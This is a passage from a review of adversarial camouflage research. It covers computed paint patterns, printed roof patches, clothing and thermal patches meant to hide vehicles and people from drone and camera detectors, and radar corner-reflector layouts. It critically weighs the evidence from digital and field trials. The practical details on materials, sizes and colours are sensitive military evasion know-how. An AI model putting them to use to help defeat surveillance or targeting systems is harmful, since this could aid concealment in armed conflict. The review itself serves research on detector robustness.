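With an early version of the scheme, YOLOv8 no longer detected a truck but labelled parts of the bodywork as apples or suitcases, which could have drawn an operator's attention. The computation had left out small boxes inside the truck's outline. Once the team included them, the false objects disappeared.

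The scheme also worked on detectors of other designs, though less well. Average precision fell from 0.84 to 0.32 for Faster R-CNN, an older two-stage detector, and from 0.64 to 0.24 for another detector, FCOS. But FCOS still detected the truck in 55 percent of the pictures, down from 75 percent. Judged by average precision alone, the truck would seem much safer than it was. The team did no physical tests.

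*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) describes a simpler approach, which edits photographs of vehicles so that their paint resembles the surroundings or other things in the scene. The designs also fooled detectors that were not used to create them, and they worked in a physical test. However, the method does not model a vehicle's 3D shape, its materials or changes of viewpoint.

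### What practical limits cost

A computed pattern may need a colour printer, a vinyl wrap costing $2,000 or more, and a trained person to fit it. *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues, 2024) measures how much of the effect remains when a crew has fewer resources. The team, from Carnegie Mellon University and the US Army Research Laboratory, restricted the pattern to squares of about 15 centimetres, kept it off areas such as the windows, and limited the colours. In the strictest case, they allowed only five colours taken from the background, so that a crew could paint the pattern by hand or apply it as stickers.

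They also changed the car's shape, adding bulges that could stick out by a set fraction of its width. They attacked three detectors together (RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv5) in simulated overhead views. To calculate the success rate, they subtracted the number of cars the detector newly found from the number it newly missed, then divided by the number it had found before. If a detector had found 100 cars, then missed 50 of them and found 6 others, the rate would be 44 percent.

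The team computed every design in a simple renderer, then tested it again in Blender, which models light more realistically.

| Design | Simple renderer | Blender |
|---|---|---|
| Whole car, any colours | 95.8% | 70.0% |
| Whole car, 15 cm squares, any colours | 94.8% | 63.8% |
| Windows clear, any colours | 75.8% | 44.4% |
| Windows clear, 15 cm squares, five set colours | 12.7% | 44.6% |
| Whole car, 15 cm squares, five set colours placed at random | 3.2% | 20.2% |
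| Ordinary paint, bulges up to 40% of the car's width | 89.8% | 78.9% |
| 15 cm squares, five set colours, bulges up to 20% of the width | 89.3% | 77.9% |

At a resolution of 12.5 centimetres per pixel, using coarse squares weakened the patterns only slightly, and keeping the windows clear weakened them far more. The cheapest design almost failed in the simple renderer but hid 45 percent of cars in Blender, as many as a full-colour pattern that also left the windows clear. The reason is uncertain, but two of the three detectors were noticeably less accurate in Blender even on unaltered cars, which may have made them easier to fool. Random squares also worked better in Blender.

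In the Blender simulations, changing the car's shape fooled the detectors better than any paint did. The team considered large bulges impractical because they are expensive to build and make a vehicle harder to drive. A canvas-and-frame structure on a parked truck might be easier, but the team did not build one or test any other physical design. The detectors were also trained only on rendered images. On real aerial photographs, their average precision was between 49 and 64 percent, compared with at least 80 percent for versions trained on real photographs.

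### Changing the light

The previous section described how Lou and colleagues searched for the worst viewing conditions. They also tried to make a pattern work in different light, since the same paint looks different at noon and at dusk. They photographed a car from many sides and rebuilt it in software with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents an object as a cloud of soft, coloured blobs.

The ordinary version of this technique stores light and surface colour together, so a blob can have a different colour from each direction. An optimizer can therefore produce a pattern that changes with the viewer's position, which no one could print. Lou and colleagues stored the surface colour separately, so they could relight the car during the computation without changing its paint.

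They computed the pattern against YOLOv3 and tested it on 4,320 simulated pictures covering six kinds of weather and light, four distances, and views from ground level to directly overhead. Across YOLOv3 and five other detectors, average precision fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Without the separate treatment of light and colour, it fell only to 0.13. Two large, broadly trained vision models resisted much better, with average precision falling from 0.90 to 0.74 for DINO and from 0.94 to 0.67 for GLIP. If drone makers move to such models, patterns computed against small, older detectors may lose most of their value.

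Lou and colleagues also put printed stickers on a 1:24 scale model car and photographed it from 20 to 50 centimetres away, equivalent to about 5 to 12 metres for a real car. They did the same with several earlier patterns, known by their acronyms. The table gives YOLOv3's average precision, so lower numbers mean the car was better hidden.

| Pattern | Simulation | Model car, all light | Model car, normal light | Model car, low light |
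|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| DTA | 0.35 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| ACTIVE | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| GCAC | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| Lou and colleagues | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

The simulated and photographed views covered different angles and distances, so comparing the results does not isolate the effect of printing. But the ranking of the patterns also changed. GCAC beat ACTIVE in simulation but was clearly worse on the model car, where the two were about equal in normal light and GCAC failed almost completely in low light. A designer relying on the simulation would have chosen the worse of the two for an attack at dusk.

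### Camouflage for clothing

Soldiers cannot easily wear conspicuous patterns, so *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, starts from colours that armies already use. The method scatters 256 points over a square and gives each a colour from a fixed palette, such as forest or desert. Every pixel takes the colour of the nearest point, which produces angular patches like those of traditional splinter camouflage. The computer can move the points but not change the colours.

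The pattern reduced average precision by only 0.02 to 0.06, compared with random patterns in the same colours, when it was pasted as a flat patch onto photographs of people. The researchers then used it to replace the clothes of computer-generated people. With the most effective palette, a set of night colours, YOLOv10 scored 0.70 when the points were random and 0.26 when they were optimized. These scores include stricter overlap requirements, so they are not comparable with the truck results above. The patterns also lowered the scores of other YOLO models from versions 9 to 12 by an average of 0.37, though one large model's score fell by only 0.18.

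The computed pattern worked no better than a random one when the researchers kept its shapes but switched to another palette, so an army could not compute one design and reprint it in different colours for forest, desert and town. Changing a single colour mattered less, shifting average precision by up to 0.17 in the pattern they examined, but fading, mud or a bad batch of dye could alter several colours at once. The researchers left physical tests and colour calibration for later work.

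In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed clothing specifically to fool detectors on drones. Their method renders a moving person from random directions, at several sizes and in light estimated from the background, and favours military colours. They argued that a detector may still place an accurate box around the person when its confidence is lowered, so their method reduces the overlap between the person and any "person" box that scores above its confidence threshold.

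They counted a success when no such box overlapped the person by at least a tenth. The pattern computed against Faster R-CNN succeeded in 93 percent of cases on that detector and in 40 to 96 percent on seven others. Training without varying the person's size lowered the rate on Faster R-CNN to 59 percent. A pattern computed against YOLOv8 transferred less well, with its success rate falling from 67 percent on YOLOv8 to 14 percent on its successor, YOLOv9.

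The pattern may have had little to do with some of these successes. One older detector, SSD, missed people at least a quarter of the time with every pattern tested, including weak ones, and the study does not report how often it missed people in ordinary clothes. The range of views was also narrow for a drone. The simulated camera was angled 2 to 18 degrees downward, so a drone 100 metres away would be no more than about 32 metres above the person.

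Yan and colleagues printed the pattern on a long-sleeved shirt and trousers, and filmed a person wearing them from a drone. They counted the frames in which a detector missed the person, and reported that the clothes stayed effective as pose, angle and distance changed. They plotted the miss rates for five detectors but did not compare them with the rates for the same person in ordinary clothes.

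### How far to trust a simulation

In simulation, researchers can change an object's paint and nothing else. That is nearly impossible outdoors, because by the time a crew has repainted a truck, the sun has moved and the drone cannot return to exactly the same position. Lian and colleagues rendered 7,200 pictures for each attack, combining three objects, ten kinds of weather, two camera heights, eight directions, five distances and three locations. Such tests reliably show which angles a pattern fails from in the simulator, and let a designer discard weak patterns before paying for paint.

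In the same exercise, Lian and colleagues found that attacks often did worse than in the papers that introduced them, and suggested that newer detectors and a wider range of conditions were responsible. Some attacks on vehicles still cut recall by more than 70 percent, but others cut it by less than 20 percent. Most worked poorly against the newest detectors. The most accurate detectors were not always the hardest to fool, so a buyer cannot judge resistance to attack from ordinary accuracy scores.

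A simulated success rate is usually best read as an upper bound on how well the pattern would work once painted, because the colours are exact, the pattern sits precisely where the designer put it, and the attacker often knows the detector's weights. But the bound is only approximate. The cheapest design of Yeghiazaryan and colleagues did more than three times as well in the more realistic renderer, so a poor result in one simulator is weak evidence that a pattern is harmless.

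Lian and colleagues also criticize how researchers model the changes a digital pattern undergoes when it is painted on an object and captured by a camera. Most apply a few simple adjustments, such as random changes in brightness or angle, but real conditions vary continuously and together. Better rendering can narrow that gap, but an attacker still would not know which detector an opponent uses. All of these studies attacked publicly available detector designs trained on public or computer-generated images, and none tested a detector from a fielded weapon.

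## Field trials with printed patches and painted vehicles

Few researchers have printed a pattern, fixed it to a full-size vehicle outdoors and filmed it from above. A trial needs a drone, permission to fly it and people to move the cars. In the two best-documented trials, both teams had patches that worked well on edited images. The printed versions often worked too in one trial, but had no effect in any frame in the other.

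### Paper sheets on car roofs

In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) tried to hide three ordinary cars, one grey, one white and one blue, from a YOLOv3 detector that they had retrained on about 20,000 overhead pictures of cars. They computed the patches with full knowledge of the detector's weights. They filmed a side street from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres.

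The researchers printed two kinds of pattern on coated paper. One was a sheet of 119 by 84 centimetres for a car's roof. The other was a set of three strips, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide, which they laid on the ground around three sides of the car. A driver could use the strips by parking inside them, without altering the car. The researchers computed the patterns from photographs of the intended sites, 780 of the street and 500 of the car park.

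They measured the patches' effect by the object score (how likely a box is to contain any object). On edited images, the roof sheet lowered this score by an average of 71 percent in the street and 88 percent in the car park. Sheets of random noise lowered it by 29 and 51 percent, respectively. The strips, which the team computed only for the street, lowered it by 81 percent, compared with 22 percent for noise.

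For the filmed cars, the researchers compared the average score in frames with and without the patch. In the street, the printed roof sheets lowered the score by 66 to 80 percent, about as much as on edited images, depending on the car, the light and whether the car was moving. In the car park, the score fell by 79 percent for the blue car, 49 percent for the grey one and only 25 percent for the white one. The printed strips lowered the score by 57 percent for the grey car and 25 percent for the white one, less than they did on screen.

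A lower score hides a car only if it falls below the detection threshold, which the team set at 0.5. Unpatched cars in the published frames scored about 0.9. A 25 percent fall would leave the white car at about 0.67, so the detector would still have marked it in a typical frame. A 49 percent fall would leave the grey car at about 0.46, just under the threshold, so the detector would probably have marked it in some frames and missed it in others.

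The team filmed 4,699 frames with patches and 526 without in the street, and 1,084 with and 1,042 without in the car park. At 25 frames a second, the patched street footage lasts only about three minutes, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Three cars are also a small sample, especially since the result varied so much between them. The team printed no noise sheets, so we don't know how much of the physical effect came from simply covering the roof. The 25 percent fall for the white car in the car park is smaller than the fall that noise alone caused on edited images of the same place.

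*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, by Woo and Lee (2026), repeats the digital part of this work for the street, with similar results. The roof sheet lowered the object score by 73 percent and the strips by 86 percent. Average precision fell from 56 percent to 6 percent with the roof sheet and 7 percent with the strips. Noise in the same two layouts lowered it to 20 and 27 percent. A cheaper layout, with strips on only two sides of the car, lowered it to 11 percent.

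The physical results in Woo and Lee's paper are those of Du and colleagues, whom the table's caption cites. All eleven ratios and the total numbers of frames match. Shrestha and colleagues cite Woo and Lee alongside the desert trial as two independent studies that found a gap between digital and physical results, but Woo and Lee's paper contains no field measurements of its own.

In its digital tests, strips computed without a penalty for fine detail (total variation) lowered the object score by only 33 percent. A moderate penalty increased the reduction to about 80 percent, but with a very heavy one, which turned the strips almost a single colour, the reduction was 47 percent. Both teams also tried adding artificial rain, snow and fog to the pictures during the computation, and both concluded that it did not help. The object scores support that conclusion, but Woo and Lee's average precision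 suggests that it did help, since it was 4 percent with the roof sheet computed with weather effects and 6 percent with the one computed without them.

### A Jeep in the desert

The trial that failed took place on a property in Kern County, California. For *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) hired a drone photographer to follow a Jeep Wrangler as it drove past cabins, trees and parked vehicles. The photographer shot most of the 22 video sequences from a height of 400 feet (about 120 metres). The RAND study described earlier appears to have used the same footage, so the two publications count as one trial.

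The team attacked four versions of Faster R-CNN. One was trained only on everyday photographs. The others had further training on satellite images, aerial pictures of cars, or drone photographs of a military Humvee. The team knew the weights of all four and computed two patches for each, measuring 160 by 160 and 320 by 320 pixels. They printed patches on several kinds and sizes of paper, including matte squares of 4 by 4 feet (about 1.2 metres), and put them on the Jeep's roof and on the ground beside its route.

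On edited images, the larger patch cut average precision from 0.45 to 0.00 for the model trained on pictures taken from aircraft, though a noise patch of the same size also cut it, to 0.27. For the model trained on Humvee photographs, the larger patch cut average precision from 0.71 to 0.02, while noise had no effect. But this second model still found nearly as many of the real vehicles, with average recall falling only from 0.77 to 0.73. Its precision fell because the patch produced many false boxes, which could waste an analyst's time but would not have hidden a Humvee.

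The printed patches were meant to work in the same way, by drawing false boxes onto themselves and suppressing the detection of real objects nearby. The team found no frame in which the patches did either. The model trained on satellite images kept labelling the Jeep a truck or a "haul truck", as it presumably would have with a bare roof.

Hartnett and colleagues then looked for the cause. They photographed the printed patches up close with a phone, and the model again drew many false boxes on them, so printing had not destroyed the pattern. A digital patch pasted into the desert footage also worked. But when they photographed the Jeep from farther back with several patches attached, the patches no longer worked. They concluded that differences in scale and lighting were the most likely explanation.

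Each pixel in the satellite images covers 30 centimetres of ground, so a patch 160 pixels wide represents an object 48 metres wide, but the team printed it only 1.2 metres wide, a fortieth of that. A high-definition frame taken from 120 metres up with a typical wide drone lens (84 degrees across) spans about 220 metres of ground, and the printed patch would fill about 11 by 11 pixels of it. In a purely digital test, shrinking the patch to 89.5 percent of its size was enough to cancel its effect.

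This makes the trial weaker evidence against patches than its negative result suggests. While computing their patches, Du and colleagues drew them at roughly the right size for the scene and varied their size, rotation and brightness. Hartnett and colleagues used such variation for only one patch, randomly changing its size by at most a factor of two, and saw no improvement. Their detectors were also poorly suited to the desert. The one trained on satellite images had an average precision of 0.05 on its own test set, compared with 0.28 for the winner of the competition that the images came from. Hartnett and colleagues describe some of their evaluation as qualitative and say they are not claiming that physical attacks cannot work.

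They also propose a standard that most research on patches ignores. A computed pattern is worth worrying about only if it works at least as well as simple camouflage or a decoy, which armies already know how to make. For example, someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over the sign. The team did not also test ordinary camouflage in the desert because the project's scope was limited, but it considered this omission less serious because the patches had failed.

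### A bound from model cars

Shrestha and colleagues tested their printable decals, described earlier, on two die-cast model vehicles, indoors and on a driveway. They took 24 pairs of photographs from almost directly above, each pair showing a vehicle with and without the decal. A model car photographed from close by fills as many pixels as a full-size car proportionally farther away, so they could calculate the equivalent full-scale height for each photograph, which ranged from about 12 to 49 metres. They counted a success when the detector found the vehicle without the decal but missed it with the decal.

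In simulation, the success rate from that angle was 12.1 percent. Of the 24 pairs, 21 matched the simulated range of heights, and none of those was a success. If the true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no success in n independent tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 21, this is 0.133, so the true rate is probably below 13.3 percent, which is consistent with the simulated 12.1 percent. The experiment was therefore too small to tell whether printing had weakened the decal. The team estimates that finding out would take on the order of 100 pairs.

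Even this bound may be too low. The 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions, which the team treats as the independent units elsewhere in its analysis. With seven units instead of 21, the same formula gives 35 percent. The only success came in one of the three excluded pairs, all taken from a simulated height below the range. In that pair, the detector's score fell from 0.57 to 0.36. Shrestha and colleagues also warn against citing their bound as a limit for full-size vehicles outdoors. Scaling preserves the number of pixels, but not the gloss of the paint, the haze or the motion of a drone.

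### The digital-to-physical gap in numbers

The table gives the result for each patch on edited or simulated images, the effect of noise of the same size on those images, and the result after printing. The figures for Du and colleagues and for Woo and Lee are falls in the object score, so higher numbers mean a stronger attack, while those for Hartnett and colleagues are the average precision that remains, so lower numbers do.

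| Trial | Edited or simulated | Noise only | Printed and filmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, roof sheet, street, 40 m | 71% fall | 29% fall | 66–80% fall |
| Du and colleagues, roof sheet, car park, 60 m | 88% fall | 51% fall | 25–79% fall |
| Du and colleagues, ground strips, street, 40 m | 81% fall | 22% fall | 25–57% fall |
| Woo and Lee, roof sheet, street | 73% fall | 29% fall | no new footage |
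| Woo and Lee, ground strips, street | 86% fall | 21% fall | no new footage |
| Hartnett and colleagues, large patch, model trained from aircraft (0.45 without a patch) | 0.00 | 0.27 | no effect in any frame |
| Hartnett and colleagues, large patch, model trained on Humvee photographs (0.71 without a patch) | 0.02 | 0.71 | no effect in any frame |
| Shrestha and colleagues, decal on model vehicles | 12.1% success | – | 0 of 21, so at most 13.3% |

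There is no single conversion factor between the columns. The same roof sheet design kept almost all of its effect at one site but lost most of it on one car at another. The edited images include every car in the test pictures, whereas the film shows only two or three cars at each site, so part of the difference may come from the cars.

### Where the effect is lost

Researchers have measured the loss of colour most carefully. When Shrestha and colleagues printed and scanned their chart of 216 colours, the typical colour came out 14.4 units from the intended one, on a scale where a difference of about 1 is just visible. Average colourfulness fell by 46 percent. A designer can avoid this loss by using only colours that the printer has reproduced, but the choice among them still matters. In a simulation with one model, three random palettes with the same number of colours, the same lightness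 and similar colourfulness gave success rates of 3.5, 11.3 and 13.6 percent. A crew that changed its ink or paint might therefore have to recompute the pattern.

The background may matter too. *Environmental Matching Attack Against Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Object Detection* (2024) describes a patch in colours taken from the surroundings. The researchers put it on a model car and took photographs to imitate a drone's view at 30 to 60 metres. On grass, the patch lowered mean average precision to 27.4 percent, compared with 30.8 percent for a rival patch that had done better on edited images. The researchers attribute the better result to the match with the grass. The difference is small, but the digital ranking again did not hold once the patches were printed.

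Glare changes the colours again after printing. The desert sun reflected off the Jeep, and dust raised by the Jeep altered the colour of the patch on its roof. How much this mattered is unclear, because the patch failed in every frame. Du and colleagues filmed the same cars in sun and in shade. The roof sheet lowered the grey car's score by 75 percent in both, and the white car's by 71 percent in sun and 80 percent in shade. In the simulations of Shrestha and colleagues, success rates ranged from 11 to 17 percent across morning, midday and evening, varying far less than they did with camera position.

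The viewing angle had a much larger effect. A flat sheet seen from 60 degrees off the vertical looks half as long as it does from directly above. The same simulations used a model that labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes around objects. The decal succeeded 29 percent of the time within 10 degrees of the vertical, 7 percent between 30 and 40 degrees, and never beyond 60. The team had computed the decal only for views within 8 degrees of the vertical, so a pattern made for a wider range of angles might fade more slowly. A drone that approaches a truck low and from the side would barely see the roof.

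A camera captures less detail from farther away. Against the same model, the simulated decal's success rate from nearly overhead fell from 69 percent at heights of 19 to 30 metres to 18 percent at 30 to 40, 7 percent at 40 to 50, and 4 percent at 50 to 63. But Du and colleagues, using a different lens and sensor, got a strong effect on the blue car from 60 metres.

Some of the loss occurs because one pattern has to work for many views. Shrestha and colleagues computed a separate printable decal for each of 24 simulated pictures, and each succeeded on its own picture. On average, these decals erased 26 percent of the vehicle's pixels outside the decal. The single decal they had computed for all vehicles and heights succeeded in 42 percent of the same pictures and erased only 3 percent of the pixels outside it. Illustrations in which a small patch makes a whole vehicle vanish may therefore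 show a pattern made for that one image, which is of little use on a moving truck.

None of the trials separately measured the effect of hiding part of the vehicle, although trees hid parts of the Jeep as it drove in the desert. Woo and Lee suggest that the ground strips lost so much of their effect when printed because they depend on their position around the car. A small error in laying them out, a change of viewpoint or an object blocking one strip disrupts the pattern, whereas a sheet on the roof stays aligned with the car. The strips also stay behind when the car drives off.

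Finally, a patch can lose effectiveness against a model it was not made for, and this loss has the least field evidence. Du and colleagues, and Shrestha and colleagues in their photographs, attacked detectors whose weights they had. Hartnett and colleagues ran all four models on every filmed patch, and the patches failed on the models they were made for as well as on the others. So no printed patch in these overhead trials fooled a detector that the patch's makers did not know. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of protecting overhead car detectors against printed roof patches, treats attacks that carry over from another model as the most practical. The successes of Du and colleagues are therefore a best case for an attacker who has to work from another model.

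### A wrapped car and a patterned shirt

Two civilian demonstrations in the summer of 2026 came closer to attacking an unknown system. Bill Swearingen, an American cybersecurity specialist, covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a computed pattern and drove it past a camera made by Flock, whose equipment reads number plates for police forces and other customers. The security company Bitdefender reported that the camera recorded the car but its detection software logged nothing. Swearingen presented the result at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas in August and said it proved the pattern worked, though the wheels had been a challenge.

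According to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026), Swearingen had spent a year on the project at home in Kansas City. A program generates a pattern, tests it against detection software and changes it if the software still recognizes the object. He says he has run about 31 million such tests and that his patterns can defeat all 11 open-source detectors he tried, some of which are used in systems associated with Flock. These results are digital and self-reported, and he has not published success rates.

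The drive past the camera is interesting because the target was a commercial system in service, with software that Swearingen did not control, but it is very weak evidence of how well the patterns work. The reports do not say how many times the car passed, at what distance or speed, or in what light. They also mention no pass by the same car in ordinary paint or a random pattern to check that the camera would otherwise have logged it. That check matters because such cameras miss some vehicles for ordinary reasons. If there was one pass and it succeeded, the reasoning behind the 13.3 percent bound, applied in reverse, rules out only success rates below 5 percent. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* calls the test a demo and notes that the project has a Kickstarter campaign, which shows a T-shirt with the patterns, so its maker has a reason to present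 it well.

The artist Simon Weckert demonstrated a shirt based on a similar idea. Koebler (2026), in *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, describes standing in front of a camera connected to a large screen, where a detector drew a green box around him and labelled him a person. The box vanished when he held the shirt in front of himself, came back when he took it away, and vanished again when he raised it.

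The repetition makes this better evidence than a single pass that the shirt caused the disappearance, since little else changed. The test does not show that the pattern was responsible, because a plain shirt of the same size would have covered just as much of Koebler's body, and he did not hold one up. He also held the shirt flat, whereas a worn one would have folds. Weckert had computed the pattern against YOLO, the same family of detectors that ran on the camera, and expects to need a new pattern for each new version. He made it in response to police cameras at Kottbusser Tor, a subway stop in Berlin, but he cannot say whether the shirt works on them because the police have not disclosed which software the cameras use.

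### Somersaults and a cardboard box

The best-known military story about fooling a detector involves no computed pattern. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about military technology, tells it in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). His source is Phil Root, an official at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Engineers spent six days training a system to detect people while Marines walked around in front of it. On the seventh day, they put the robot carrying the system in the middle of a traffic circle and invited the Marines to start from a long way off and reach it without being detected.

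All eight Marines succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres. Two hid under a cardboard box and could be heard giggling as they approached. One stripped the branches off a fir tree and walked along disguised as the tree. The most informative part, which retellings often leave out, is that several unrelated tricks worked on the same day. According to Scharre, the system had learned to recognize people walking, and these people did not look like that. They were out of distribution, like the striped trucks, though the Marines changed their movements and outlines as well as their surfaces.

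The story is secondhand, from an official recalling an exercise. Scharre leaves out details that a test report would include, such as which detector was used, its threshold, and how often it missed Marines who simply walked up to it. The eight attempts were also not independent, because in two cases a pair of Marines used the same trick together. Eight successes in eight independent attempts would have ruled out a true success rate below about 69 percent, but with fewer independent attempts the limit is lower.

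An informal trial like this can still refute a general claim. If a developer says that a system will detect anyone who approaches, one Marine who gets past it undetected under a box is enough to disprove that. Such a trial can also reveal kinds of failure that nobody thought to include in a formal test. But a commander cannot learn from it how often the trick would work again, at night, or against another model, or whether a week of training on footage of boxes would stop it from working.

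The Marines also met the standard that Hartnett and colleagues set for computed patches. Their methods cost almost nothing, needed no knowledge of the model and worked when the Marines tried them. None of the field trials with printed patterns included a cardboard box, a net or a few branches for comparison, so nobody knows whether optimizing the patterns gave the attacker any advantage over these simpler methods.

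## Trials on thermal, radar and lidar sensors

The stripes on the Russian trucks change how the bodywork reflects light. Military drones, aircraft and satellites often also carry sensors that record heat, radar echoes or distance. To mislead one of these sensors, an attacker generally has to change a surface's temperature, material or shape.

### Thermal cameras

A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that objects give off because of their temperature, usually at wavelengths of 8 to 14 micrometres. It stores one brightness value per pixel, so two inks at the same temperature look much the same whatever their colours. A person in the scene can heat or cool a surface. He can also change its emissivity, which is the radiation it gives off as a share of the most that any surface could emit at that temperature. The power leaving each square metre is

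j = ε · σ · T⁴

where ε is the emissivity, T the temperature in kelvin and σ a physical constant. Huang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *MEC-Patch*, use an emissivity of 0.15 for polished aluminium and 0.90 for industrial ceramics. At the same temperature the aluminium gives off a sixth as much radiation, so a patchwork of the two can form a pattern of dark and bright areas without any power supply.

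However, the aluminium also reflects more radiation from its surroundings. If these are at temperature Tₛ, the camera receives

ε · σ · T⁴ + (1 − ε) · σ · Tₛ⁴

If a surface were at 30 °C in surroundings at 20 °C, the aluminium would appear to be at about 22 °C and the ceramic at 29 °C. Once the surface cooled to 20 °C, both would look the same and the pattern would disappear. Huang and colleagues leave out reflection because objects on the road are usually warmer than their surroundings. That seems reasonable for a truck with a hot engine, but less so for one parked all night under trees.

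Early attackers used light bulbs or heating film in clothes, as Hu, Guo and colleagues recount in *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026). Later ones used insulating aerogel or hot and cold packs, which need no power. Fine patterns blur because heat spreads and thermal cameras have low resolution, so Hu and colleagues used cold patches with smooth edges. They computed a single layout for all wearers.

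In an outdoor trial, people wore the patches inside a transparent raincoat and were filmed from 4.8 to 8.4 metres away. An attack counted as a success when the YOLOv3 detector's score for a person it would otherwise have detected fell below 0.5. The success rate was 100 percent up to 6 metres and 85 percent at 8.4 metres. The patches stay at about 24 °C for up to ten hours. The outside of a coat can be much colder than that on a winter night, so the patches would presumably show up as warm spots.

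Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AdvDyn*, changed emissivity instead. The team, mostly from China's National University of Defense Technology, made patches of aluminium foil and insulating tape for people to wear on the upper body. Indoors, at 2 to 8 metres, the patches succeeded 94 percent of the time with a confidence threshold of 0.3, which is harder for an attacker to beat than 0.5. Without patches, the detector found 98.7 percent of the people.

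The background made a large difference outdoors. The team computed one pattern for the countryside and another for the city. They also built a panel of 24 cells whose emissivity changes with a small voltage, so the wearer can switch patterns. The table gives the success rates.

| Patch | Countryside | City |
|---|---|---|
| Foil, all-purpose pattern | 82% | 53% |
| Foil, countryside pattern | 91% | 31% |
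| Foil, city pattern | 69% | 80% |
| Panel, countryside pattern | 82% | 42% |
| Panel, city pattern | 69% | 56% |

The foil results support switching patterns, since each pattern did best in the place it was designed for. But the panel, even with the right pattern, did little better than the all-purpose foil patch. This may be because its cells can change emissivity by only 0.32 and it has half as many cells as the foil patches.

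On edited images, the foil pattern hid 81 percent of people from YOLOv5, the model it was computed against, but only 24 percent from the newer YOLOv8. Hu and colleagues found a similar spread when they computed a separate pattern for each detector. Their digital patches succeeded 90 percent of the time against Faster R-CNN and 20 percent against DETR. DETR uses a transformer, a design that relates distant parts of the picture to each other.

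These trials provide little evidence of how the patches would look from a drone. The cameras were mostly within 10 metres of their subjects, and at ten times that distance the patches would cover a hundredth as many pixels.

### Printed colours that heat up in the sun

A printed pattern can show up on a thermal camera indirectly, because dark colours absorb more sunlight and get warmer. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *CDUPatch*, used this effect to attack both kinds of camera with one printed board. They describe a surface's temperature as

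T = ( α · G / (ε · σ) + Tₐ⁴ )^(1/4)

where α is the share of sunlight the colour absorbs, G is the strength of the sunlight and Tₐ is the air temperature. For black, α is about 0.9, and for white about 0.2. At night G is zero, so the formula gives every colour the temperature of the air. The thermal pattern would therefore fade after sunset, when an army has most need of a thermal camera. The formula also ignores cooling by wind, so it overstates the contrast by day.

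The team, which included researchers from the Chinese Academy of Military Science, photographed printed colour charts with both kinds of camera and trained a small network to predict how bright each colour would look in thermal images. They used its predictions to compute patterns, printed these on foam boards 1.2 metres square, laid the boards on car roofs and filmed them from drones. They report that the boards worked at about 10 to 100 metres and from all sides, as long as the angle between board and camera stayed below 50 or 60 degrees.

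Of these thermal trials, this one comes closest to a drone searching for vehicles. Long and colleagues also say they tested the boards on detectors that the boards were not computed for, which would go beyond the overhead trials with colour cameras described earlier. But they call the assessment qualitative and illustrate it with selected frames, and they do not say how many flights or frames they counted.

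In a comparison labelled as real-world, plain boards in five colours succeeded 3 to 6 percent of the time in visible light and 5 to 11 percent in thermal images. The computed board succeeded 71.5 and 75.6 percent of the time. However, the paper also reports both of those percentages as results on edited images, so it is unclear whether they come from flights.

### Radar images

Synthetic aperture radar sends microwave pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and combines the echoes from successive positions into an image. Many published attacks use MSTAR, a collection of radar images of military vehicles that two US defence agencies produced in the 1990s. The radar worked at 9.6 gigahertz, a wavelength of about 3 centimetres. A coat of ordinary paint of any colour is far thinner than that and barely affects the echo.

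Someone on the ground can add metal to the scene. The simplest way is to use a corner reflector, which has three metal plates that meet at right angles and send a radar pulse back the way it came. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a reflector one foot wide can have a radar cross-section (the size an object appears to a radar) of 500 square metres. In their simulations, described earlier, placing reflectors on vehicles made a detector much less accurate.

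An attacker rarely knows which direction a satellite will look from, so Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, computed reflector layouts meant to work from any direction. Each reflector gives a strong echo over about a quarter of a circle, so four facing different ways cover every side. The team used a computer to adjust the reflectors' positions and angles on and around the vehicle so that a classifier would mislabel it from as many viewpoints as possible. The success rate is the share of images that the classifier labelled correctly without the reflectors but wrongly with them.

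With four reflectors, each 30 centimetres wide, the rate was 69 percent, compared with 41 percent for three and 82 percent for eight. When four reflectors were placed at random, still covering every side, the rate was only 7 percent, so nearly all of the effect came from the computed layout. The cause is much clearer here than in most tests of printed patches, where simply covering part of the object often explained much of the effect. Layouts computed against one classifier, AConvNet, also fooled another, AlexNet, 77 percent of the time.

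However, the attack changes only the label the classifier gives the vehicle. Each MSTAR image shows one vehicle near the centre, and the classifier only chooses among ten types. If it mistakes a tank for a bulldozer, an analyst can still see a bright object to check, and the reflectors make it brighter. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues consider reflectors a poor way to hide a vehicle.

When Lemeire and colleagues reviewed the field, nobody had built and flown such an attack. They note that researchers routinely call these attacks "physical" although every evaluation has been a simulation. A Chinese review, *SAR目标识别对抗攻击综述*, calls such work pseudo-physical. It criticises researchers for adding reflections to the finished image instead of following them through the process that forms it, and for offering no way to carry out the attack in three dimensions.

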